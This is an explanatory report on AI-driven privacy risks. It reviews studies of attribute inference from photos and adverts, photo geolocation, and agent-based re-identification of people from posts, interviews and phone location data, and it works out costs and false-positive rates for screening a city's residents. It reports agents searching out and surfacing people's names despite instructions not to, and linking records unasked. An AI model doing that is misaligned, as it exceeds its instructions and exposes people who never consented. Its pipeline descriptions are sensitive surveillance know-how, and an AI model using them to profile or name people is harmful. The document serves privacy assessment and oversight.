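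Photos can reveal a person's circumstances as well as their appearance. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, asked 251 volunteers from 31 occupations for ten photos each, along with the true values of twelve attributes ranging from age and income to daily routine and personality type. The researchers' system analyzed each photo, compared photos in small groups, and then re-examined the images for anything it could not yet infer. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 90.5 percent on average. Fifty people with higher education, who could use search engines, scored 75.5 percent on a sample of 50 profiles. They took about eleven and a half minutes per profile, while the system took under three and a half.

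When the researchers asked the same model for a profile without using their more elaborate system, it scored 62 percent from five photos and 80 percent from ten, and an eleventh photo added almost nothing.

The 90.5 percent is probably a high estimate, for several reasons. The researchers had asked the volunteers to choose photos that subtly reflected their attributes, so every set contained clues. Some volunteers supplied similar public images instead of their own. For attributes such as income and health, a near miss earned partial credit. For age, region, occupation and personality type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded how close each answer was. It was also the model with the best results, so it was partly grading its own answers. The study compared the system with people and with other models, but not with a baseline of always guessing the most common value. The system's advantage over the human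 judges is still informative, because they worked from the same photos.

### Where a photo was taken

A cloud provider that already knows where each photo was taken does not need to infer it. Inference matters for photos that have lost this information, such as those copied from social media.

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could locate 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, after removing famous landmarks and anything that directly stated the location. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7 percent of them within 1 kilometre of the right spot and 58.5 percent within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents a photo. Half of its guesses were within about 9 kilometres, but the average error was 521 kilometres because a few were very far off.

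How precisely the model located a photo depended on the kind of clue. Plants, climate and terrain narrowed it down to a region, while exact locations mostly depended on small details. Some kind of sign appeared in 69 percent of the photos that the model placed within 1 kilometre of the true location. In tests with a weaker model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, erasing such clues cut the share of photos located within 1 kilometre from 17 to 11 percent. Replacing them with false clues that pointed to another plausible place cut it to 2.5 percent. People could alter their photos this way before posting them, but this cannot protect photos that an agency or company already holds.

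Results depend heavily on which photos the researchers choose. Jin, Li and Sun (2026) report in *VeilLens* that the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2 percent of unprotected test photos within half a kilometre of their true location. Gemini 3 Flash did much worse in the test by Shi and colleagues, but the two figures are not directly comparable.

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified a more serious fault in standard test sets. In most of the sets examined, between 56 and 98 percent of the test photos came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data. A specialised system could therefore score well by recognising a photographer's habits instead of the place. When the researchers removed this overlap in two of these sets, the previous leaders fell to third and fourth place, behind two general-purpose models. Earlier rankings had therefore understated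 the privacy risk from general-purpose models relative to specialised tools.

Giving a model tools brings a smaller gain. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that could search the web for similar images, and it beat OpenAI's o3 model by about 3 to 5 percentage points. With outside clues, it also answered "unknown" less than half as often. Answering more often makes it more useful to an investigator, but also more likely to send one to the wrong address. The models declined to answer when a photo carried a visible notice against trying to locate it. Such a notice works only if the model complies, so it would be unwise to rely on it against an agency that chooses its own model.

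An agency with many photos of one person is more likely to place at least one of them correctly than to place any single photo correctly. If the chance of placing each photo within 1 kilometre were 25.7 percent, and the chances were independent, the agency would correctly place at least one of ten photos about 95 percent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because people take many photos in the same few places. The agency would also not know which guess was right unless several agreed.

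### Profiles from adverts alone

The adverts people see can reveal something about them, even though, unlike posts and searches, people do not choose them. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, stopped letting advertisers target users by sensitive categories such as political beliefs and health causes. Adverts can still be revealing because Meta's software decides who sees each one, partly by predicting who will respond.

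In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can infer about people from the adverts they are shown. Their data came from 891 Australian Facebook users who had answered a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser add-on that recorded their adverts between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each of about 435,000 adverts, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the user, and combined the summaries into a profile. The model's input included nothing the users had written.

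| Attribute | Model | Always guessing the commonest value in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 36.5% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41.2% | 20.8% |
| Education | 44.9% | 21.8% |
| Employment | 62.0% | 56.7% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9.1% | 9.3% |

The model's age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. It picked the exact income bracket no more often than random guessing would, although its mistakes were slightly closer to the truth.

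The gender result is less impressive than it looks in the table. The census baseline always guessed the gender that is more common in Australia, and it was right for only 36.5 percent of these users. The other gender must therefore have made up 63.5 percent of the sample, so always guessing that gender would have been right that often. Compared with this fairer baseline, the adverts added about 11 percentage points of accuracy. The same problem affects the results for party preference, where the national baseline was right for only 3 percent of users.

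Six people also judged 100 single browsing sessions. They guessed gender correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5. The best model was much more accurate on education (51 percent against 34 percent for the people) and employment (53 percent against 38 percent). Chen and colleagues estimate that human judges cost 223 times as much as the model. They warn that an ordinary browser add-on, such as an ad blocker or coupon finder, already has the permissions needed to collect this data. An inventory should therefore include logs of the adverts people have seen, even though these contain nothing people wrote about themselves.

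### Email, and assistants that read everything

Email is probably the most revealing thing in many holdings, but there is little open evidence on what models can infer from it, because mailboxes are private. Researchers have long used emails from Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001, but Staab and colleagues point out that such collections generally lack the confirmed details about the writers needed to score a model's guesses. They counted leaked or lawfully obtained internal messages among the data that an attacker might use, but their own tests used Reddit posts. The idea is not new, as they cite work from 2007 on profiling people from their English emails.

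The studies of posts and chats show that models can pick up indirect clues in ordinary prose and connect them across months of writing. There is no obvious reason why this would not work on email. Mailboxes also contain signatures, delivery addresses, payslips and appointment reminders, so for many attributes a model would only have to find the right message, without inferring anything.

The accuracy figures from studies of posts and chats do not carry over to email. Other people wrote much of what is in a mailbox, so a model could wrongly attribute a friend's illness or a relative's debt to the account's owner. Work email is more formal than a Reddit comment and may contain fewer clues to age or background. Newsletters and marketing messages are more like adverts. It is not known whether accuracy on email would be higher or lower overall. The studies also do not measure what a mailbox reveals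 about the owner's correspondents, who never agreed to the provider's terms.

Some consumer assistants can now search a user's mail, photos and calendar on request, so a single model can already read several kinds of private data. Everyday use of these assistants is weak evidence of how accurately a stranger could profile the user. Users ask about things they already partly know, and they notice many of the mistakes but don't count them. An outside analyst with the same access would lack the user's knowledge for catching mistakes.

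### Running a test on a real holding

Published studies can suggest what to expect, but the people whose records are in a particular holding may differ from Reddit users or Australian volunteers. An agency or company that proposes mass analysis should therefore test it first on the kind of records it would cover, with the version of the model it would use, and repeat the test when the model changes.

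The test needs volunteers who let the agency analyse their own records and who answer a questionnaire before the model runs. Their answers provide a reliable standard that human readers' guesses from the same text cannot. Volunteers may guard their privacy less than other people, so the agency should recruit widely and report how they differ from the people in the holding. The volunteers' email correspondents have not consented, so the testers should ignore facts about them and delete the copied emails afterwards.

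The agency should run the model twice, once on the complete records and once after removing direct statements about the volunteers. The first run shows what the programme would learn, and the second shows whether redaction would be a safeguard, as an agency might claim. The testers should decide how to score each answer, including whether a near miss counts, before they see any results. They should not let the model mark its own answers. They should let it answer "unknown" and report how often it does, since a model that must always answer will produce a confident-looking profile of everyone.

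Testers should compare every score with the score they would get by always guessing the most common value among the volunteers. Using national figures instead can make a weak result look strong, as the advert study shows. If a model scores 76 percent on an attribute that 70 percent of volunteers share, it is only six points better than guessing, which may not justify reading everyone's messages. Comparing the model with a simpler method is also useful, because if a short form or a conventional classifier does nearly as well, the agency has a less intrusive option.

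Reliable results for a subgroup require enough people in it. The 212 Indian donors included only 38 women. The model recognised 53 percent of them from their ChatGPT histories, with a margin of error of about 16 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take nearly 400 people in each group. For a small minority, that means recruiting more of its members than a random sample would include.

Some attributes may be too sensitive to test. Zaman and Garimella asked their Indian donors about caste but did not have the model guess it, because that could lend legitimacy to automated caste profiling. An agency that reaches the same conclusion about an attribute should also bar its programme from inferring it, since the people whose data it holds, unlike the donors, did not volunteer.

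The agency in the hypothetical city wants to know who is "likely to organise a protest", which is hard to test because no questionnaire can establish what someone will do. The nearest substitute is to ask volunteers whether they organised a protest in the past year, then check whether the model can identify those who did from their posts and movements from before the protest. Few people will say yes, so even a test with 1,000 volunteers might include only a handful of organisers. If the agency cannot find enough organisers to measure how often the model is right, it has no evidence that its list would be better than chance.

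## Testing whether records without names can be traced to people

The hypothetical city's plan depends on whether anyone can trace the phones in its location file to their owners. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested claims that data without names is anonymous. They found early on that most records are distinctive, but linking one to a name took skilled work that was rarely worth doing. AI agents can now do much of that work.

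### Three older results

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in data that contained no names. According to Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, she needed only his date of birth, sex and postcode, which also appeared beside his name in a voter list. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) examines one such list, which covered 54,805 voters in five postcodes. Five postcodes, two sexes and a century of birth dates allow 365,000 combinations, so most of the voters probably had a combination to themselves.

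She estimated that 87 percent of people across the United States were unique on these three facts, according to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. Golle repeated the calculation with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63 percent. That is still most of the population, but anyone who quotes the higher figure should give the lower one too.

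Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a data-mining contest. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings could usually find that subscriber's record, even with the dates off by two weeks. Ratings of popular films do little to identify a person, but most people also rate some films that few others have seen. By comparing the records with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, Narayanan and Shmatikov identified the records of known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

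Movements are just as distinctive. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) cites a 2013 finding by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues that four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95 percent of 1.5 million phone users. The rate falls only slightly in a larger population. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimated that four points would still single out 93 percent of people among 60 million. The rate also varies by place. In Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75 percent, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

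### From a unique record to a name

A record is unique when no other record in the set has the same combination of facts. Naming its owner requires a second source that links those facts to a name, and one may not exist. Sweeney later tested this on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who make their DNA data public. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 of them had given their postcode, date of birth and sex, and she named 241, or 42 percent. The project confirmed that 97 percent of those names were right, counting nicknames as correct. If the national estimates hold for these volunteers, many more of them had unique records than she could name.

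Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* replied that her work should not count as an indictment of de-identification. That is fair for a table with only a few details about each person. The Data Privacy Lab estimates that giving people's county instead of their postcode cuts the share who are unique from 87 to 18 percent, so a publisher can solve much of the problem by giving less precise details. This works much less well for a month of movements or years of posts, which contain hundreds of details, and somebody might know any few of them.

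Location records unique to one person used to be hard to link to a name. In 2007, Krumm used two weeks of GPS readings from 172 drivers to estimate where each lived, then looked up the addresses in a phone directory. He could name only about 5 percent of the drivers, according to Thees and colleagues. The readings often pointed to the wrong house, and the directory had no entry for 43 percent of the drivers' addresses.

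A persistent investigator could have checked employers' websites, social media and local news until only one candidate fitted, but that might have taken hours for each person. Specialists could write programs to match data in tables, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did, but prose has no columns to match. Most people who wrote under invented names were safe because nobody would go to the trouble of finding them.

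### Four stages that replace the investigator

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses ordinary prose to match people across collections, as an investigator would. It takes a person from one collection, such as LinkedIn, where people describe their careers under their real names, and looks for the same person in another, such as Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, many of whom use invented names. The researchers withheld their code but published an outline with four stages.

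1. Extract. A language model reads a person's posts and condenses them into a short profile of their work, location, interests and passing remarks.
2. Search. Software turns each profile into a list of numbers, so that profiles with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can then quickly compare one person with tens of thousands of candidates and keep a shortlist.
3. Reason. A model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate, or none. A more capable model then examines that one pair.
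4. Calibrate. The system gives each match a confidence score, and whoever runs it chooses the score below which it gives no answer. A stricter cut-off produces fewer names but also fewer wrong ones.

Lermen and colleagues tested this on 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, so the correct matches were known. They removed names and links from the Hacker News accounts and searched a pool of about 89,000. With the cut-off set so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, the system identified 45.1 percent of the people. An older method, adapted from the Netflix study, identified 0.1 percent. Without the reasoning stage, the new system identified 4.4 percent, so most of the gain came from having a model read and compare the profiles.

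The 45.1 percent figure is less precise than it looks. The system made only four or five mistakes at that setting, so one more or one fewer would move the cut-off. Elsewhere the researchers report 33 percent for what appears to be the same test. Both figures are hundreds of times the older method's result.

The researchers also gave the job to an AI agent that could search the web. They tested it on 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed links, handles and other direct identifiers, but kept details such as employers and towns. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. It gave no name for 86, and the published counts leave out one person. Running the agent cost a few dollars per person.

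Matching accounts by the films people discussed was much harder. For 9,781 Reddit users, the researchers treated each person's comments in the main film forum and in smaller film forums as two separate accounts. They then tried to match the accounts using only the films discussed, with estimated ratings and dates. For nearly half the users, only one film appeared in both accounts.

| Test | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
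|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, new system | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Film discussions, all users | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Film discussions, one film in common | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Film discussions, ten or more in common | 48.1% | 17.0% |

In the film results, the risk of being identified depends heavily on what people have written. It is very low for someone who mentions a single film but real for someone who has discussed ten in both places. An overall figure such as 2.8 percent can hide a small group of very exposed people, who are often the most active users.

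### How far these results carry

The system finds fewer people as the pool of candidates grows, but the decline is slow. At 90 percent precision, it found 68.3 percent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated a drop of about nine points for each tenfold increase, which predicts 45 percent among 1 million candidates and 27 percent among 100 million. The larger prediction is for a pool more than a thousand times the size of any they tested, and a pool that big would contain many more near-identical people.

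The tests also relied on people who had linked their own accounts. These people are not trying to hide, and they may reveal more than someone who is. Lermen and colleagues accept that this probably inflates the share of people found. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about them. A later study of interview transcripts casts doubt on that assumption. Everyone Lermen and colleagues searched for in these tests also had a true match in the pool, which raises the measured precision.

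*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the general finding. The researchers repeated the Netflix matching with AI agents and a smaller pool of 1,000 subscribers. Given two approximate ratings, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2 percent of the time, against 56.0 percent for the older method. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found it 53.3 percent of the time, so the choice of model matters. The researchers also took 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006, choosing ones that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access put names to ten of them, and the researchers found public evidence to support each match. Because the 40 were chosen as promising cases, this rate does not apply to AOL's users in general.

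Journals often hide authors' names from reviewers, but models can sometimes also work out who wrote a paper. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models that started with a few possible authors for a paper got the author right on the first guess 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for human researchers.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI tool had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details, including names. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. The scientists discussed published work in 24 of these, and a model with web search matched six of those 24 to specific publications. Some of the publications were theses, which have one author and so identify the scientist. A match to a paper with several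 authors only narrowed the possibilities to those authors.

Other teams tried the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly. Ko and colleagues found six, but could not tell whether they were the same six as Li's, because neither team disclosed identities. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews. Their first pass gave 124 confident answers, but 60 pointed to the published dataset itself and three to a business. They then repeated the search and kept the cases in which the same person came up repeatedly, which left 43 people, or 3.4 percent. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but a system can make the same mistake several times, and nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers.

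Li reported the problem to Anthropic a day after the release and suggested taking the data down. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts published and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for most of the interviews included an assurance that nothing participants shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which they could reasonably have taken as a promise of anonymity. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted to weak technical skills. More of the scientists may become identifiable as they publish the work they described.

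To measure accuracy, Wen and Li needed interviews whose subjects they knew, so they generated 822 artificial ones from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models named the subjects of 47 to 48 percent of these interviews, far above 3.4 percent, partly because everyone in the set had a public presence. With web search switched off, three of the models still named 15 to 28 percent using what they had learned in training, so cutting off a model's internet access is not enough to prevent re-identification.

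When the models were confident, they identified professors correctly 90 percent of the time and actors 48 percent of the time. A professor's subject, university and publications usually point to one person, whereas an actor shares film credits with a large cast. An error rate measured on one group, such as programmers, may therefore not hold for another. Mistakes also harm people who have nothing to do with the records. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person 82 percent of the time.

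### The Swiss location study

In a June 2026 study, Thees and colleagues tested location data of the kind that brokers sell. Forty-three volunteers in Switzerland gave their real home and work addresses, and the researchers generated three weeks of artificial phone readings around each person's addresses instead of tracking them. The readings included gaps, noise and invented leisure stops, and were modelled loosely on a real broker's file.

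The AI system looked for where a phone was at night and where it was during working days, and converted both locations to addresses. It then checked the Swiss register of buildings to see how many homes were at the night-time address. If the building was a house, the system searched public directories, employers' websites and social media for a resident who also matched the workplace. It stopped whenever the evidence was too weak.

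The system named 18 of the 43 people correctly (42 percent) and one wrongly. The researchers had searched by hand and judged that 25 of the 43 could be named from public sources, so the system found 72 percent of those. Each attempt took about 17 minutes without human involvement.

Flats were a major obstacle because a phone's position can identify a building but not a floor or a door. Of the 43 volunteers, 22 lived in buildings with more than one household. Sparse public records were the other obstacle. Only 19 volunteers appeared in a public residential register, and the system found those people more easily. When no name was attached to an address, the system could identify the person only if an employer's page or a personal website supplied the missing information.

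But some of that protection came from the system rejecting names it could not confirm. In two of the cases where it gave no answer, it had found the right name and rejected it. A less careful operator would have used those names and probably made more mistakes as well.

The 42 percent figure comes from only 43 people, so its margin of error is about 15 points. One of the 19 names was wrong, but the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 25 percent. The researchers ran each case only once, so they do not know how much the results vary between runs. Real data could make the task harder, because its positions may be less exact, or easier, because it includes real visits to clubs, churches and clinics. Countries without a register of buildings would give the system less to work with. The study shows that the method works on some people, but not how often it would work across Switzerland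 or in a city elsewhere.

### Whether removing more than names helps

Publishers often remove more than names. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) studied a public file of the movements of 100,000 phone users in Japan. The publisher had hidden the city and the dates. The researchers compared the pattern of busy and quiet areas with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, and Nagoya fit best. The pattern of working days and holidays matched only one period, in the autumn of 2019, and a sharp drop in movement fell on the day a typhoon struck.

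With the real places and dates restored, two points were enough to single out about 97 percent of users. A user's home and work areas alone singled out 68 percent, and adding another place the user regularly visited raised this to 91 percent. Mishra and colleagues deliberately did not go on to name anyone, so their results show that the records are unique, but not how many people someone could name from them.

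They also tried adding random errors to every position. Noise with a radius of 1 kilometre still left Nagoya recognisable, and settings strong enough to protect people distorted the data so much that it lost much of its value. A buyer who wants to study traffic might accept somewhat less precise data, but the hypothetical city wants to pick out individuals, and any protection that worked would prevent that.

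Redacting prose has similar limits. Wen and Li took 143 of their artificial interviews in which at least one model had identified the subject, and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the subject in 85 percent of them, using ordinary phrases such as a description of a role together with a project and its dates. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, preventing every model from identifying the subject in 44 of the 143 interviews, but it also made the interviews untrue. Some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

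A model told not to identify anyone can still find people's names. Given such an instruction, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro named none of the 143 subjects correctly, but its search results contained the person's name in 62 percent of cases. An auditor who reads only the answers would miss this, so the log should include the model's searches.

A model can also link records without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave agents two tables of ten records each, one with names and one without, and asked for an ordinary business analysis. Only one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70 to 80 percent of cases, while GPT-5 did so in at most 25 percent. The small tables made this an easy task, but the result means that an agency could re-identify people by accident when it joins two files for another reason.

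### How to test a claim that data is anonymous

An assessor should first ask whether the seller claims only to have removed the names or also claims that nobody can trace the records, which is a prediction that can be tested. The assessor should also ask whether each phone keeps the same code throughout the file, because a constant code links all of a phone's records into a history of its user. Daily totals for each district are usually much safer, provided that no total is so small that it describes only one or two people.

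A uniqueness check takes little work and needs no names. The assessor can draw a random sample of phones and count how many have a combination of home and work areas that no other phone in the file has. If nearly all the sampled phones share their combination with many others, the claim has some support. If most are unique, as in Nagoya, the claim is in doubt, and the assessor should go on to test whether anyone can match the records to named people.

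The test requires volunteers who agree to let testers try to identify them. For the city's file, the volunteers could record their movements for a month in the seller's format. The testers should keep the volunteers' names where the AI system cannot reach them, and use the strongest model that a likely attacker could get. The volunteers should include people who live in flats, people with little public presence, and people who are easy to find. For each group, the testers should report correct names, wrong names and refusals separately. They should also run each case several times, since different searches may lead to different people.

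The test must include the sources that the actual holder has, because the holder may easily trace a file that a stranger would find hard to trace. Thees and colleagues used only public information, but a city may have property records, utility accounts and school enrolments that list the residents of each flat. Those lists could remove the obstacle that stopped the Swiss system, because the workplace might then be enough to pick out one resident of the block. A related question in European law is whether someone is reasonably likely to identify the person.

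Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If a test identifies none of its volunteers, the true identification rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of volunteers, at the usual 95 percent confidence. A test of 43 people that identified nobody could not rule out a rate of 7 percent, or 70,000 people in the city's file of 1 million phones. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 volunteers with none identified, and 1 percent of the file is still 10,000 people. The assessor should decide before the test how many identifiable people would be too many.

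Records that pass the test may also become traceable later, because people keep publishing new information about themselves and others, and models improve. Wen and Li found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named far more people than a smaller OpenAI model from April 2025. The assessor should set a date for repeating the test and ask whether the holder could still withdraw the data if the data failed, since a company cannot recall a file it has sold or published.

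## Working out the cost and the errors of screening a population

By testing a model on volunteers, the city's privacy officer can learn what it infers from one person's records and whether it can name that person. But the city wants to analyse a million phones. The cost per phone determines whether the city can afford to screen everyone, and the error rate determines how many residents it will wrongly suspect.

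### How cost used to protect people

Scattered records are hard to assemble, and for a long time this difficulty, called practical obscurity, protected people whether or not a law did. Someone's arrests, debts and lawsuits might all be in public files, but a stranger had to visit several courthouses to read them. The US Supreme Court relied on the idea in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record even though the separate entries had been public. Lermen and colleagues apply the term to people who write online under invented names.

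This kind of work once took a lot of labour. During the Vietnam War, the US Army had 1,500 domestic intelligence agents. In American RadioWorks' *Chris Pyle*, the former Army captain who exposed the programme in 1970 recalls that they reported from 300 offices. They mainly vetted people for security clearances and monitored dissent as a secondary duty.

The usual figure for the programme's size, at least 100,000 civilians, comes from the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972). The subcommittee's staff called it a guess, made after allowing for duplicate files and files on dead people. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of a Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, also estimates 100,000, for the period from the mid-1960s to 1971, but it may be repeating the earlier figure. Since the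 agents had other work and built the files over several years, nobody can say how many hours a file took. But even with that many people and offices, the Army covered only about one American in 2,000.

The Army also never joined its files together. The subcommittee's staff picked 100 well-known people from one Army computer's records, searched for them in another's, and found only 22. They concluded that the files were fragmentary, often incorrect and of no use even to the Army.

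### What it costs to analyse one person now

Recent studies have measured the cost of using an AI agent to identify people from their data. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each attempt to name the writer of a set of online posts. Thees and colleagues paid an average of $2.24 for each attempt to name a phone's owner from its movements.

In the third study, *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their system only the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The system searched the public web and, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, collected about 96 details per person. Of these, 93 percent were correct, which leaves about seven false details in each profile. Human experts found only 15 details per person, but all of them were correct.

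Academics leave unusually many public traces, so the researchers repeated the test on 30 volunteers with varied occupations. The system, running on a different model, found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92 percent of them.

| Task | Starting point | Cost per attempt | Time per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a writer (Lermen and colleagues) | Posts without names | $1 to $4 | Minutes | 67% named correctly |
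| Naming a phone's owner (Thees and colleagues) | Three weeks of simulated readings | $2.24 | 17 minutes | 42% named correctly |
| Profiling a known person (Chen and colleagues) | Name and employer | Under $3 | 21 minutes | 96 facts, 93% correct |

The "under $3" figure is probably well above the true cost of a profile. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. Chen and colleagues used prices of about $0.63 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, and each profile took about 565,000 tokens in total. At those prices, a profile would have cost $2.83 if the model had written every token and 35 cents if it had only read them. An agent that searches the web reads far more than it writes, so the true cost was probably closer to the lower figure.

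These are costs per attempt, and some attempts fail. Thees and colleagues spent about $96 on 43 phones and named 18 owners correctly, or $5.35 per correct name. The figures also exclude the cost of building the system, buying the data and employing people to run it.

Human analysts are not always prohibitively expensive compared with the model. The experts in the profiling study took about 18 minutes per person, which at an assumed $50 an hour comes to $15, at least five times the model's cost. But profiling a million people at that speed would take 150 analysts working full-time for a year. A city could not easily hire that many, whereas a small team could run the software.

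### The bill for a million phones

At $2.24 per phone, trying to name the owners of all 1 million phones would cost the city $2.24 million. It would also take 17 million minutes of computing. The city would finish in about 12 days if it ran 1,000 sessions at once, but would need about eight years if it ran only four, as the Swiss researchers did.

Nobody has tested that many sessions. Thees and colleagues note that public directories try to block heavy automated traffic, and that their small study could not measure how much this would slow a larger one. A city that used its own property and utility records would largely avoid the problem. The researchers also expect that agencies could run smaller models on their own machines, which would lower the cost further and leave no record of the work with an AI company.

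The same method would cover 100,000 people, as many as the Army had files on, for $224,000 in little more than a day. The comparison favors the model, because the Army's agents collected much of their information themselves, while the city would start with data that others had gathered. The budget should also include the purchase price of that data.

The city would have little reason to pay for a full attempt on every phone. A model could first read a 10,000-token summary of each phone's movements and answer in 100 tokens whether the phone was worth a closer look. At the prices in the profiling study, which are for a model from 2025, this filter would cost about two-thirds of a cent per phone, or $6,760 for all of them. If it kept 2 percent of the phones, full attempts on those 20,000 would cost $44,800, bringing the total to about $52,000 instead of $2.24 million. The city would need to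 redo the sum with the current price of its chosen model, but even if the filter cost ten times as much, the total would be only about $112,000.

The filter reduces accuracy. If it discarded one in five of the people the city was looking for, and the next stage found 90 percent of the rest, the programme would find 72 percent overall.

The filter would still read the movements of all 1 million people. An official could truthfully tell the council that the city had examined only 20,000 phones in depth, so a council member should ask how many phones the model had read at any stage. The lower price could also remove a check on the programme. An agency would probably ask the council for $2.24 million, but it might find $52,000 in its existing budget.

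### Why most of the names would be wrong

Suppose 500 of the million phone owners are planning to organise a protest. The base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is in the population searched, is then 0.05 percent, or one person in 2,000. Suppose also that the system correctly flags 90 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

The system would correctly flag 450 organisers. It would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 999,500 people, or 9,995, so the list would have 10,445 names, of which about 4 percent would be right. The wrong names far outnumber the right ones because so few of the people screened are organisers.

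| Share of non-organisers wrongly flagged | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 0.005% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Making the system better at finding organisers would hardly help. Even if it found all 500, precision at the 1 percent false-alarm rate would be under 5 percent. For nine in ten flagged names to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only one in every 20,000 non-organisers.

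A vendor could truthfully describe the system in the first row as "99 percent accurate", because it is right about 99 percent of the million people, but a system that flagged nobody would be right about 99.95 percent of them. A vendor could also quote a high precision from a test in which organisers were common. In a test on 500 organisers and 500 other people, the same system would flag 450 people correctly and five wrongly, for a precision of 99 percent. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the people in the test had the trait.

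The city could measure the two rates separately and combine them with an estimate of the base rate. It would need to recruit known organisers to see how many the system catches, and a large random sample of residents to see how many it wrongly flags. To show that the system wrongly flags no more than one in 20,000, the city would need to test about 60,000 residents without a single false alarm.

A supporter of the programme could argue that even the worst list in the table is useful, because a person on it is 86 times more likely to be an organiser than a resident chosen at random, and nobody expects an investigator to treat every lead as proven. This argument is fair when the next step takes little work and does not harm the person flagged, such as a second look at records the city may already lawfully use. It is much weaker when the next step is a police visit, because for every organiser,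 the police would visit about 22 people who are not organising anything.

The city would still have to identify the owners of the flagged phones, which would cost about $23,400 at $2.24 each. If the Swiss results held, which is uncertain, it would correctly name the owners of about 190 phones belonging to organisers and about 4,200 belonging to other people. It would also attach the wrong name to about 240 phones, so some people would come under suspicion because of someone else's movements.

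### When few people have a match

The same arithmetic applies to linking records to names, because some of the people an agency searches for will not be in the collection it searches. Lermen and colleagues express this as a formula. Let *p* be the share of people searched for who have a true match in the collection. Among those people, let *R* be the share that the system matches correctly and *W* the share that it matches to the wrong person. Let *F* be the share of people without a match for whom the system gives a name anyway. Then:

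precision = *pR* / (*pR* + *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When everyone has a match, *p* is 1 and the last term is zero. As *p* falls, that term comes to dominate, and precision depends almost entirely on how often the system gives no answer for people who have no match.

To estimate these rates, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and had the system match the two. They ran it on 5,000 users whose later history was in the collection and 5,000 whose was not. They then calculated the results for other values of *p*. They report that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system would find at least 9 percent of the matches while keeping 90 percent of its answers correct.

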